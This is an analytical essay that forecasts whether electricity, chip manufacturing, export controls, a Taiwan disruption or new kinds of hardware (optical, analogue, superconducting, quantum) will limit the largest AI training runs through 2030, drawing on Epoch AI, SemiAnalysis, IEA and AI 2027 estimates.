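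The grid operator PJM, which covers parts of the Midwest and the Northeast, is already short of capacity. Its capacity auction for 2027/2028 left it with a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a deficit of about 6.5 GW. A single 6 GW training cluster on that grid would nearly double the deficit. New plants will not close it quickly. Since 2020, developers in PJM have cancelled about 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements, mostly because of problems with permits, financing or late equipment.

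### Generating power on site

Developers who cannot wait for the grid can build their own power plant next to the data centre, an arrangement known as "behind the meter". Most of these plants burn natural gas. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. Developers care most about when they will get power. A utility may promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 without penalty, while on-site plants can start sooner and let the developer control the schedule.

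Large companies have already committed to on-site power. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft has contracted for over 5 GW of on-site capacity this year and that Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus. Meta has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to PJM's grid.

An isolated plant needs spare generators to cover maintenance and breakdowns. The IEA calculates that on-site gas capacity has to exceed a data centre's demand by 30–70%, so a 6 GW cluster would need between 7.8 and 10.2 GW. The plant also has to handle rapid changes in load. Server load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, which could mean 3 GW in a 6 GW cluster. Operators use batteries to absorb these swings. AI developers can save some money on backup because a training run can restart after an interruption. Many of Meta's AI data centres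 have an availability target of only 99% and no backup generators.

The IEA is much less optimistic than SemiAnalysis about how fast these plants will arrive. It expects on-site gas to supply about 15–27 GW to data centres worldwide by 2030. It also doubts that building power on site is faster at large scale while gas turbines are scarce. When it checked US projects by satellite, only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. Plans have still kept growing. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that by August 2026 the agency had counted about 180 GW of planned gas plants linked to US data centres, almost as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union.

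If the IEA is right, a 6 GW cluster running only on its own gas plant would use about 30% to 70% of the world's on-site supply in 2030. SemiAnalysis expects annual demand for on-site equipment to pass 50 GW by 2029, and the same cluster would account for less than 12% of that.

### Training across several sites

A developer could also avoid the limits of a single site by dividing the training run among several. Each site processes part of a batch, and after each batch the sites combine their updates to the model's parameters. Combining the updates takes time because signals have to travel between sites and the links have limited bandwidth.

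Epoch AI calculated that a signal would take about 55 milliseconds to travel round an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting major US data centres. Combining the corrections takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run could make about 240 million updates. With the batches of 60 million tokens from the latency-wall example, a size that GPT-4 is rumoured to have reached, the limit would again be about 6e31 FLOP. Distance therefore would not prevent a run of 2e29 FLOP.

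The amount of data is a bigger problem. The corrections for a model with 16 trillion parameters, at 8 bits each, come to 128 terabits, and the usual method of combining them sends this amount about twice. A network switch available in 2024 could carry 51.2 terabits a second, so each update would take about five seconds. In 300 days, the sites could make about 5 million updates and process 3.1e14 tokens. That is about 20 tokens per parameter, and the whole run would take

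6 × 1.6e13 parameters × 3.1e14 tokens ≈ 3e28 FLOP

A run of 2e29 FLOP would need more switches. By the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 41 trillion parameters, and the sites would have to finish an update every 1.9 seconds. Data travel between sites would take up part of that time, so each link would have to carry about 365 terabits a second, the capacity of seven such switches. Epoch AI thinks 8 to 32 switches per pair of sites are achievable. It expects faster switches to raise the capacity of these links to between 4,000 and 20,000 terabits a second by 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Extra fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

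Real training runs have covered much shorter distances than this loop. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, and EPRI reports that data centres 15–50 miles apart have been successfully synchronised. Sites that close together may still depend on the same strained regional grid. The calculation also relies on the rumoured batch size. If batches were half as large, the sites would have to exchange data twice as often.

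Splitting the run doesn't reduce the total power it needs, so the limit becomes the share of national capacity that one developer can control. In 2024, Epoch AI expected US data centres to grow from about 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW by 2030. It set aside 60 GW for uses other than AI, which left 30 GW. It guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one run:

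30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

Each of these inputs is uncertain, so Epoch AI gives a range of 2–45 GW, enough for training runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. A year later, Epoch AI considered more than 50 GW of US AI capacity plausible by 2030. With the same shares, one developer could then use about 13 GW.

The 80% share looks high. OpenAI spent only a small part of its research compute on final training runs in 2024, and customers now compete for the same chips. If a developer could spare only 40%, the 13 GW would fall to 6.6 GW, which is still slightly more than the training run in Epoch AI's first estimate would need.

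### Will power run out first?

In a 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel argues that power in the United States will not be the obstacle and that chips will run short first. He does not think the grid can keep up, but he argues that developers have many other ways to generate electricity and can afford to use inefficient ones.

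Only three companies make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind of gas plant, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-powered generating equipment. Developers can use converted aircraft engines, ship engines, diesel-type engines or fuel cells, or combine solar panels with batteries. Patel expects that by the end of the decade each of these will supply tens of gigawatts, and all of them together will supply hundreds. He says data centres have already ordered hundreds of gigawatts of such equipment.

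The price difference hardly matters to an AI developer. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, but Patel thinks developers could pay as much as $3,500 because electricity is a small part of the cost of running a chip. If the price of power doubled, an hour on an H100 would cost about $1.50 instead of $1.40.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about cost in 2024. It estimated that by 2030 the power supply for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, even if the developer had to pay for new power plants. It still ranked power as the first constraint because it wasn't clear how fast anyone could build the plants and power lines. Given that uncertainty, it chose to assume that supply would not exceed the forecasts of utilities and independent analysts. Its ranking therefore depends on 2024 forecasts, which did not include the on-site plants developers have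 ordered since.

Some of those forecasts now look low. Epoch AI allowed for 50 GW of new US data-centre capacity in six years, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 21 GW in 2026 alone. Patel expected Anthropic to have 5 or 6 GW by the end of 2026 and OpenAI slightly more. If he was right, each company already has about as much power as Epoch AI's 2030 training run would need, although that power is spread over many sites, runs less efficient chips and is mostly used for other purposes.

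SemiAnalysis's figures are hard to check because they come from its own models and it sells the data behind them. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, call the firm's earlier forecast of over 28 GW of US AI demand by 2026 "very accurate", but EPRI put US AI capacity at only 5 GW in August 2025. SemiAnalysis and EPRI must be counting different things, unless capacity grew more than fivefold in about a year.

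The forecasts for 2030 are just as far apart. SemiAnalysis expects the data-centre capacity added each year in the United States to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030. If it grows at a constant percentage rate, the four years after 2026 add about 215 GW in the United States, while the IEA expects about 120 GW worldwide by the end of the decade. The IEA has less reason to exaggerate demand for power equipment, but its projection also allows for shortages of memory and packaging, so its lower figure doesn't show that power is the limiting input.

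Patel concedes some of the difficulties. He suggests that the United States could free up 200 GW, a fifth of its grid, if batteries and small power stations covered the few hours of highest demand each year, but says the regulation for this would not be easy. He also calls labour a "humongous constraint". The Abilene site employed about 5,000 people for 1.2 GW. At that rate, a 6 GW cluster would need 25,000 workers, and 100 GW would need more than 400,000. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel expects factories in Asia to preassemble larger parts of data centres, so that fewer people have to work on site.

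The other difficulty is the wait for equipment. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A utility that orders them at the end of 2026 will get them in 2029 or 2030 and will still have to finish the plant. Patel says Google has already paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Developers without such orders will depend on equipment that arrives sooner but is less efficient, or on capacity that others have reserved.

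Patel's argument is convincing for a run of 6–8 GW in 2030. Even on the IEA's projection, such a run would need less than a tenth of the AI capacity the world adds by then, and the developer could divide it among several sites. Power is more likely to limit faster growth, because a 16 GW run would exceed the 13 GW that the largest developer could plausibly assemble. With the chips and run length in Epoch AI's first estimate, 13 GW would allow a run of about 4.6e29 FLOP, and a single 5 GW campus about 1.8e29 FLOP.

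## Will there be enough chips?

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030, at 2e29 FLOP, would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. That is a hundred times the capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's first cluster in Memphis, in early 2025. Chipmakers would have to produce many more than that, because no developer gets the whole output.

### From wafer to working chip

Chips are made on silicon wafers, where lithography machines print circuits layer by layer. The finest layers need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's place in AI, estimates that there will be about 700 EUV machines worldwide by 2031.

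TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge wafers. Between 2014 and 2023, it increased its capital spending by 15% a year but its wafer output by only 8% a year. Epoch AI estimated that output could grow by 27% a year if spending rose by 50% a year. But a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build, which means much of the capacity for 2030 depends on decisions TSMC has already made.

AI companies have mostly avoided this wait by outbidding other customers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment still use most leading-edge wafers. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of them in 2025, or roughly 400,000. A single buyer has taken a far larger share before, when Apple bought around 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023.

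Little high-bandwidth memory can be diverted from other uses, because hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys it. Manufacturers make it by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. They expanded production quickly in 2024, partly by converting existing DRAM lines, but taller stacks are harder to make. Newer AI chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200, so memory output has to grow faster than the number of chips.

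TSMC then joins the processor dies and memory in its CoWoS packaging lines. New lines need equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff, but packaging capacity has grown much faster than wafer factories have. In 2024, TSMC planned to expand it by 60% a year, but monthly capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers at the end of 2023 to 70,000 two years later, or 2.2x a year.

| Stage | Growth in supply | Share used by the four largest AI chip designers in 2025 |
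|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 1.08x a year, 2014–2023 | about 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 1.9x in 2025, by value | over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | 2.2x a year, 2023–2025 | over 90% |

Even with spare capacity at every stage, making a chip and installing it in a data centre takes months. TSMC makes the processor die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before shipping. Installation can then take up to three months, although CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had cut this to weeks by late 2025.

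### From wafers to training compute

A supply forecast has to estimate how many chips the wafers will yield, how fast the chips will be, and how many of them one developer can use for a single run:

chips in the run = world stock × developer's share × share of its chips used for training

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI projected that factories would produce 10 to 37 million leading-edge wafers in total by 2030. It assumed that about 20% of them would go into AI chips and that production of these chips would grow by 30–100% a year. One developer would own 10–40% of the resulting stock.

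The assumption about training came from a simple argument. Suppose a developer uses as much compute to serve a model as it used to train it. If it trains the next model with four times that amount while serving the current one, training takes 80% of the total.

Epoch AI's median estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 9e29 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 8e14 8-bit operations a second, so the run would take about 130 days. The range was 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents, enough for runs of 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. Even the bottom of the range was about enough for the expected run of 2e29 FLOP. If all of TSMC's most advanced capacity had gone into AI chips from 2024 on, runs of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP would have been possible.

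If the developer owned 20% of all AI chips and used 80% of its share, the median would require a world stock of 100 million ÷ 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 625 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, so the stock would have to double every year to reach that level by the end of 2030.

### Grading the AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) covers a shorter period and can already be checked. Dean wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, but his estimates of chip supply depend little on that scenario. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027, or about 2.25x a year.

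Dean split this growth into better chips and more of them. Nvidia's Rubin chip would be six times as fast as the H100 but use 2.4 times as much silicon, so speed per unit of silicon would rise 2.5x in three years, or 1.35x a year. He expected packaging and memory lines to double their raw capacity every year, but reduced this to 1.65x a year because newer chips are harder to make. Together, these give growth of about 2.2x a year.

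Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database provides the figures to test this, but it defines the stock of chips slightly differently from Dean. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, while Dean multiplies speed by the number of bits, which usually gives the same ratio. Epoch AI covers five chip designers and does not subtract retired chips. Dean includes any maker's chips that are at least nearly as good as the A100.

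The larger difference is between chips sold and chips in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were in operation. Dean adds up chips produced, so sales are the right comparison. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an earlier count, dated 8 January 2026, of only "more than 15 million". That count probably left out the last quarter of 2025, since Epoch AI now puts sales up to September at about 16 million.

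| End of year | Dean's forecast (H100-equivalents) | Chips sold, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million at current growth |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 120 million at current growth |

The last two entries in the right-hand column are extrapolated from sales, which were about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian summary of Epoch AI's data, reports that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026. From 12 million in mid-2025, that gives about 31 million in mid-2026, the same as the extrapolation.

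Dean's forecast for 2025 was close partly because two errors cancelled out. His starting stock was about a quarter larger than Epoch AI's data imply, but he expected it to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, and it tripled. Some of the gap at the start may come from older chips that Epoch AI doesn't track. On current growth, the stock will reach 100 million around October 2027, slightly earlier than he forecast.

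The exact lead means little because the sales figures are estimates. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) calculates them by dividing revenue by estimated prices, since few companies publish the number of chips they sell. Most of the resulting intervals extend about 1.5x in either direction. Growth may also be slowing, but Epoch AI's evidence for this is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin. Google's chips show no such lull. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents.

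Dean was much further off on electricity. He expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that its first 15 million H100-equivalents draw over 10 GW for the chips alone, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents need about 27 GW.

### What one developer can use

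In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing capacity five leading developers used at the end of 2025, including rented chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
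| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6 million chips, less than a third of all those sold. A company can also own chips that it doesn't use for training. Google, for example, owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, but about half of this went to its cloud business, and other products such as recommendation systems used part of the rest.

A single training run uses far less than a developer's total computing capacity. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its capacity to serve users, and the other half had to cover experiments as well as training runs. Grok 4 was trained on 100,000 to 200,000 chips, which was 1–2% of those sold by mid-2025. Under Epoch AI's 2024 assumptions, a single run would have used 8–32% of them.

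Dean uses a more cautious split for 2027. He expects the leading developer to have 15–20% of the world's chips, but to use only about 20% of them for training runs. Experiments take 35%, and generating training data another 20%. If the leader owned 20% of the 625 million H100-equivalents implied by Epoch AI's median, one run could use

625 million × 0.20 × 0.20 = 25 million

In 130 days, these chips would perform about 2.2e29 FLOP. The expected run for 2030 would still be possible, but the large margin in the 2024 study would be gone. The split is an average, though, and a developer could put more of its chips into one run for a few months and postpone other work.

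The leaders' shares are also growing. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, faster than the 3.4x a year that Dean expected for the leading company. OpenAI also buys from its competitors' suppliers and, like other developers, can rent capacity. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than chip sales have grown.

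AI companies can expand their computing capacity faster than the world's total grows for only a few years. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

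### The Europe 2031 scenarios

Europe 2031 extends the supply forecast to 2031. It starts from the AI 2027 team's work but predicts slower growth because of shortages, mainly of EUV machines. In its forecast, world capacity would rise from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031, with annual growth falling from 2.2x to 1.25x.

The project has two scenarios that differ in where the chips go. In the default scenario, Europe has slightly over 5% of the world's capacity in 2031, China 15% and the United States a little under 70%. In the epilogue, an ambitious European policy raises Europe's share to 15%, mostly at the expense of the United States. The world total is the same in both because chip factories are already working close to full capacity. Comparing the scenarios therefore doesn't show how uncertain that total is.

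Comparing this forecast with the others requires converting gigawatts to H100-equivalents. Europe 2031's 30 GW and Epoch AI's 20 million chips sold imply about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the start of 2026. If efficiency keeps improving by 1.28x a year, 370 GW would power roughly 850 million H100-equivalents five years later. This is more than the 625 million in Epoch AI's 2024 median, despite the slowdown.

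### Memory or lithography?

Memory is now the scarcest input. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that all three major suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI also finds that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

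Part of the demand for chips comes from serving models. Epoch AI has an index of how many AI agents' requests a chip can handle at once, which depends heavily on memory. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Buyers are getting chips better suited to inference, an improvement that a forecast in FLOP does not capture.

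The memory shortage may ease. TSMC relieved the earlier packaging shortage by expanding faster than it had announced, and memory companies have a similar incentive to expand because their customers are willing to finance it. But DRAM makers also need ASML's EUV machines, so producing more memory increases demand for them.

Patel expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030. Europe 2031 uses his estimates to calculate that the world's EUV machines could produce enough AI chips for 780–870 GW between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. Its own forecast requires about 340 GW of new capacity, around 40% of that. If the stock of AI computing and its efficiency keep growing at their current rates of 2.5x and 1.28x a year, power would grow by about 1.95x a year and reach 850 GW after five years. Nearly every EUV machine would have to make AI chips, so growth has to slow by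 then unless ASML delivers more machines or chip makers get more from each one.

Wafer supply gives a similar date. AI used about 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025. If AI chip production grows by 1.65x a year and wafer capacity by 1.15x, as Dean assumes, that share would pass 50% in 2029 and 70% in 2030. If production grew by 1.85x a year, as recent sales suggest, AI would need half of all leading-edge wafers in 2028. Once phone makers have few wafers left, AI companies would gain less by outbidding them.

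Dean expects chip production to grow only about 1.25x a year after 2027 because of the wafer limit. With chips improving 1.35x a year, sales measured in H100-equivalents would still grow 1.7x a year. Starting from the extrapolated sales for 2027, the world's stock would reach about 450 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029 and 800 million a year later. It would pass Epoch AI's implied 625 million in mid-2030.

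Patel is therefore probably right that lithography will slow growth around 2030. The slowdown would not rule out a run of 2e29 FLOP, but it would make faster growth difficult. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run at the start of 2030 would take about 7e29 FLOP. That run would need nearly 80 million H100-equivalents for 130 days, or about a sixth of all the AI chips in the world, compared with 1–2% for Grok 4.

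### Export controls

US export controls affect where chips go more than how many the world makes. In December 2024, Samsung shipped about $1.4 billion of memory to Chinese customers, a large amount in a market worth $18 billion that year. New US rules then stopped most of this trade, and American chip designers bought nearly all the available memory in the second half of 2025.

Estimates of China's capacity depend on which chips they include. Europe 2031 uses Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate that China has about 5% of the world's H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that about 10% of AI computing capacity has ended up there since 2022, including chips made in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher estimate, 2.8 million H100-equivalents or 14% of all chips sold by the end of 2025, because it adds smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies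 use remotely in other countries. A separate calculation based on how much compute Chinese models need gave nearly the same number.

China's own production is still small. You and your colleagues estimate that Huawei's 2025 output was equivalent to 530,000 H100s, about 4% of the world's additions that year. Huawei relied on TSMC for processor dies and on foreign suppliers for memory until the controls tightened, so it now has to replace several stages of the supply chain at once.

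Changing the export controls would have a modest effect on the world's largest training run. If looser rules doubled China's share of chips from 10% to 20% while world production stayed the same, everyone else would lose about a ninth of their chips, which is equivalent to less than two months of growth at 2.5x a year.

Export controls matter more for the largest Chinese training run, but they don't prevent a large one. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's. At 40% utilisation, which Huawei's chips may not achieve, it could perform about 7e26 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than Grok 4's estimated training compute.

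### A disruption in Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would do far more damage to supply. Insurance Journal (2026) describes five scenarios from Bloomberg Economics, ranging from rapprochement to a war between the United States and China. Such a war would severely reduce the world's access to processors and cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output. Bloomberg Economics did not think war was imminent.

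Governments would have little time to respond. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which US officials and industry representatives worked through a scenario where China tried to unify with Taiwan. They found that there were generally no good short-term options for replacing the lost chips. China would suffer too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply.

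If chip deliveries stopped, developers could keep training on the chips they had. If this happened at the end of 2027, the world would have about 120 million H100-equivalents. A developer with a fifth of them could use 20% of its chips for a 130-day run of about 4e28 FLOP, about 80 times as large as Grok 4. With 80% of its chips, it could reach 1.7e29 FLOP, but it would have to give up most of its research and its service to customers. If deliveries stopped a year earlier, both runs would be about 60% smaller.

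The date of the disruption would therefore determine the size of the largest run for several years. Factories outside Taiwan would still supply some chips, but replacing the lost capacity would take at least four to five years, the time needed to build a new leading-edge factory. Meanwhile, older chips would fail, and developers would be trying to raise money during a severe recession.

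## What would hardware built on new principles change?

The number of operations a gigawatt or a wafer can support depends on the kind of chip. The forecasts of electricity and chip supply all assume that AI processors will keep switching electric charge in silicon transistors. In the new-principle branch, another kind of hardware does some of the computation, which changes the limits that electricity and chip supply place on training compute.

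Many improvements that sound radical belong in the extrapolation branch because the chips still use CMOS transistors, so the energy limit that Ho and colleagues estimated still applies. Examples include stacking transistors in layers, placing memory on top of processors and designing circuits only for matrix arithmetic, all of which can make chips much faster. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, the 2023 essay with the memory-limited scenario, makes the same division. It estimates that specialised chips could bring a speed-up of up to tenfold. Computing without transistors could in theory bring a gain of 5 to 1,000 times, but the essay calls this "very uncertain" and says it may never happen.

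### Computing with light

An optical processor can represent a number as the brightness of a beam of light. Components dim the beam by adjustable amounts, which multiplies the number by a weight, and detectors add up the light from many beams. The device can therefore multiply a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one pass. It also avoids charging metal wires, which accounts for about half the minimum energy of a CMOS operation.

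The most advanced peer-reviewed demonstrations are two processors described in *Nature* in April 2025. One, from the American company Lightmatter, combines six chips with 50 billion transistors and a million optical components, according to the company's *A New Kind of Computer*. It ran an image classifier, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games without changes to the models. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic on a small image test.

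The processor is less energy-efficient than the older H100. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 8e11 operations per joule. The H100 reaches 1.4e12 operations per joule and is about 15 times as fast.

The other processor, PACE, comes from Lightelligence, the company where Liu and colleagues work, which is known in Chinese as Xizhi Technology. PACE multiplies by a 64 × 64 matrix in 3 nanoseconds, and it solved certain optimisation problems about a hundred times faster than commercial graphics chips. The matrices in language models are far larger, so an optical processor has to work through them in small tiles.

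Larger optical arrays take up a lot of space because the channels that guide the light cannot be much narrower than its wavelength of several hundred nanometres. Physics World reports that each of Lightmatter's four 128 × 128 cores measures 14 by 25 millimetres, and that members of the team think a single die could hold a 512 × 512 array. At the present element size, that array would cover about 5,600 square millimetres. A lithography machine prints at most about 860 square millimetres in one exposure, so the components would have to shrink considerably.

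Precision is another obstacle, because the energy an optical calculation needs rises exponentially with the precision of the result. Neural networks also apply a nonlinear function between matrix multiplications. Parto, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *High-speed reservoir computing using photonic integrated circuit optical parametric oscillators* that optical chips had not yet performed both kinds of operation at very high speed using only light. A processor that can't do both with light has to convert the signals to electricity and back, which takes time and energy.

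Neither demonstration involved training. Lightmatter's processor ran models that ordinary chips had already trained, and PACE solved optimisation problems. The largest optical training experiment, reported in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024), used a different kind of device. Training normally passes the error back through the layers one at a time. Wang, Müller and colleagues instead multiplied the final error by a fixed random matrix and sent the result to all the layers at once. The device did this multiplication by passing laser light through a material that scatters it at random. At its highest resolution, it performs 1.5e15 operations a second on less than 30 watts, which is about 36 times as efficient as an H100. But it can multiply only by that one random matrix, so graphics chips had to do the rest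 of the training.

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.07 billion parameters, of which 330 million received the optical signal directly. Training took about 20 hours, compared with two for ordinary training on the same graphics hardware. The run made two passes over 1.2 million tokens, so by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, it used about 1.5e16 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 30 billion times as much. The optical method does better when layers are wide. In the largest of a series of simpler networks, it took 13.09 milliseconds per example, about 2% less than the ordinary method's 13.39.

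Lightmatter now concentrates on optical links between chips, which it describes as today's problem. According to its *Building What Comes Next*, the company showed four racks of production hardware for these links in 2025. These links belong in the extrapolation branch of a forecast because companies already make them and they carry data between conventional chips.

### Analogue computing in memory

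Conventional chips use much of their energy to move weights between memory and processor. An analogue in-memory chip avoids this by multiplying where it stores the weights. It has a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing, whose conductance represents a weight. The chip applies the input to the rows as voltages, and the current through each resistor is the voltage times the conductance. The currents add up along each column, giving the product of the weight matrix and the input. Representing numbers as voltages or currents also saves switching energy, as Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026).

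For some tasks, the measured gains are large. TechRider's *China lansează cip AI analog cu o viteză și eficiență fără precedent* reports that a chip from Peking University, described in *Nature Communications* in January 2026, was 12 times faster than advanced digital processors and over 200 times more energy-efficient. But the chip was factorising matrices for recommendation systems and image compression, which is far simpler than training a language model. In the same month, researchers in Milan published an equation solver in *Nature Electronics*. Cronaca Milano's *Un chip “intelligente” che riduce consumi e tempi di calcolo* (2026) reports that it has two 64 × 64 arrays and is made with a standard CMOS process.

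Analogue chips can also run small language models. In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues fitted a model with 7.1 million distinct weights onto a single chip. Llama 3.1 405B has 57,000 times as many parameters.

Training is harder because the chip has to keep changing its weights. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) describes three difficulties: an electrical pulse cannot change a resistor by less than a certain step, upward and downward pulses have unequal effects, and the corrections to a weight are small differences between large numbers. If one training example calls for a change of +10.0 and another for −9.9, the sum is 0.1, so a 1% error in the first number is as large as the result.

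Most analogue training studies stop at a few million parameters. In a simulation based on measurements of real devices, Wu and colleagues reached 123 million by calculating the corrections digitally and saving up small changes until they were large enough for a pulse. The model's error fell with size almost as fast as in digital training, in proportion to N^−0.231 instead of N^−0.238, where N is the number of parameters, but it was somewhat higher throughout.

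The digital part limits how much energy this design can save. Computing the corrections takes two of the six operations per parameter per token. If that step stays digital, the energy used for arithmetic would fall at most threefold, even if the analogue arrays used no energy.

A Chinese company, Anatrix, uses analogue circuits for a different part of training. Its AX100 chip represents a matrix equation as a circuit and reads off the answer once the circuit settles, in under 100 nanoseconds. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* reports that the chip cut the computation needed to update two AI models by 92% and 56%. The models had only 2.93 million and 2.72 million parameters, according to 张 (2026), in *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世*. The figures come from the company, and they provide little evidence about the computation needed to train a model a hundred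 thousand times larger.

### Superconducting and reversible logic

Superconducting logic avoids losses in the wires. Its switches, called Josephson junctions, are thin barriers between superconductors, and they work at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. In 2021, a team at Yokohama National University published a 4-bit processor with over 20,000 junctions. Each junction used about 1.4e-21 joules each time it switched, far less than a transistor uses.

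Cooling uses up much of this advantage. Thermodynamics requires at least 70 watts of refrigeration for each watt of heat at that temperature, and real refrigerators need several hundred to a thousand. At a thousand, each switch uses 1.4e-18 joules of electricity. This is far below what today's transistors use, but slightly above the range that Ho and colleagues give for transistors at the CMOS limit. Any advantage over the best possible CMOS chips would therefore have to come mostly from the wires.

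The larger obstacle is scale. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, four million times as many switches as the Yokohama processor. Josephson junctions are also much larger than transistors, and engineers have no superconducting memory dense enough to hold a large model.

Reversible computing avoids Landauer's minimum by never discarding information, so the circuit can recover most of the energy it uses. It also has to switch slowly. For a wire with resistance R and capacitance C that charges to voltage V over a time T much longer than RC,

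energy lost ≈ (RC ÷ T) × CV²

Charging ten times more slowly loses a tenth as much energy, but the chip also runs at a tenth of the speed, so the developer needs ten times as many chips. At the prices from Ho and colleagues, replacing one H100 with ten slow chips would add $270,000 in hardware costs and save $2,700 in electricity over five years. Reversible chips would have to become very cheap before this saved money.

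Practical work is at an early stage. In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a test chip had recovered part of its energy, but the chip is still far from a processor that could train even a small model.

### Quantum computing

A quantum computer can solve certain problems in fewer steps than a conventional computer. Ulmann and colleagues give factoring large numbers as an example. Training a neural network differs because it consists mainly of ordinary arithmetic on trillions of tokens, and the computer has to read all that data whatever method it uses. Nobody has shown a quantum algorithm that would train a large language model with fewer resources than conventional chips need.

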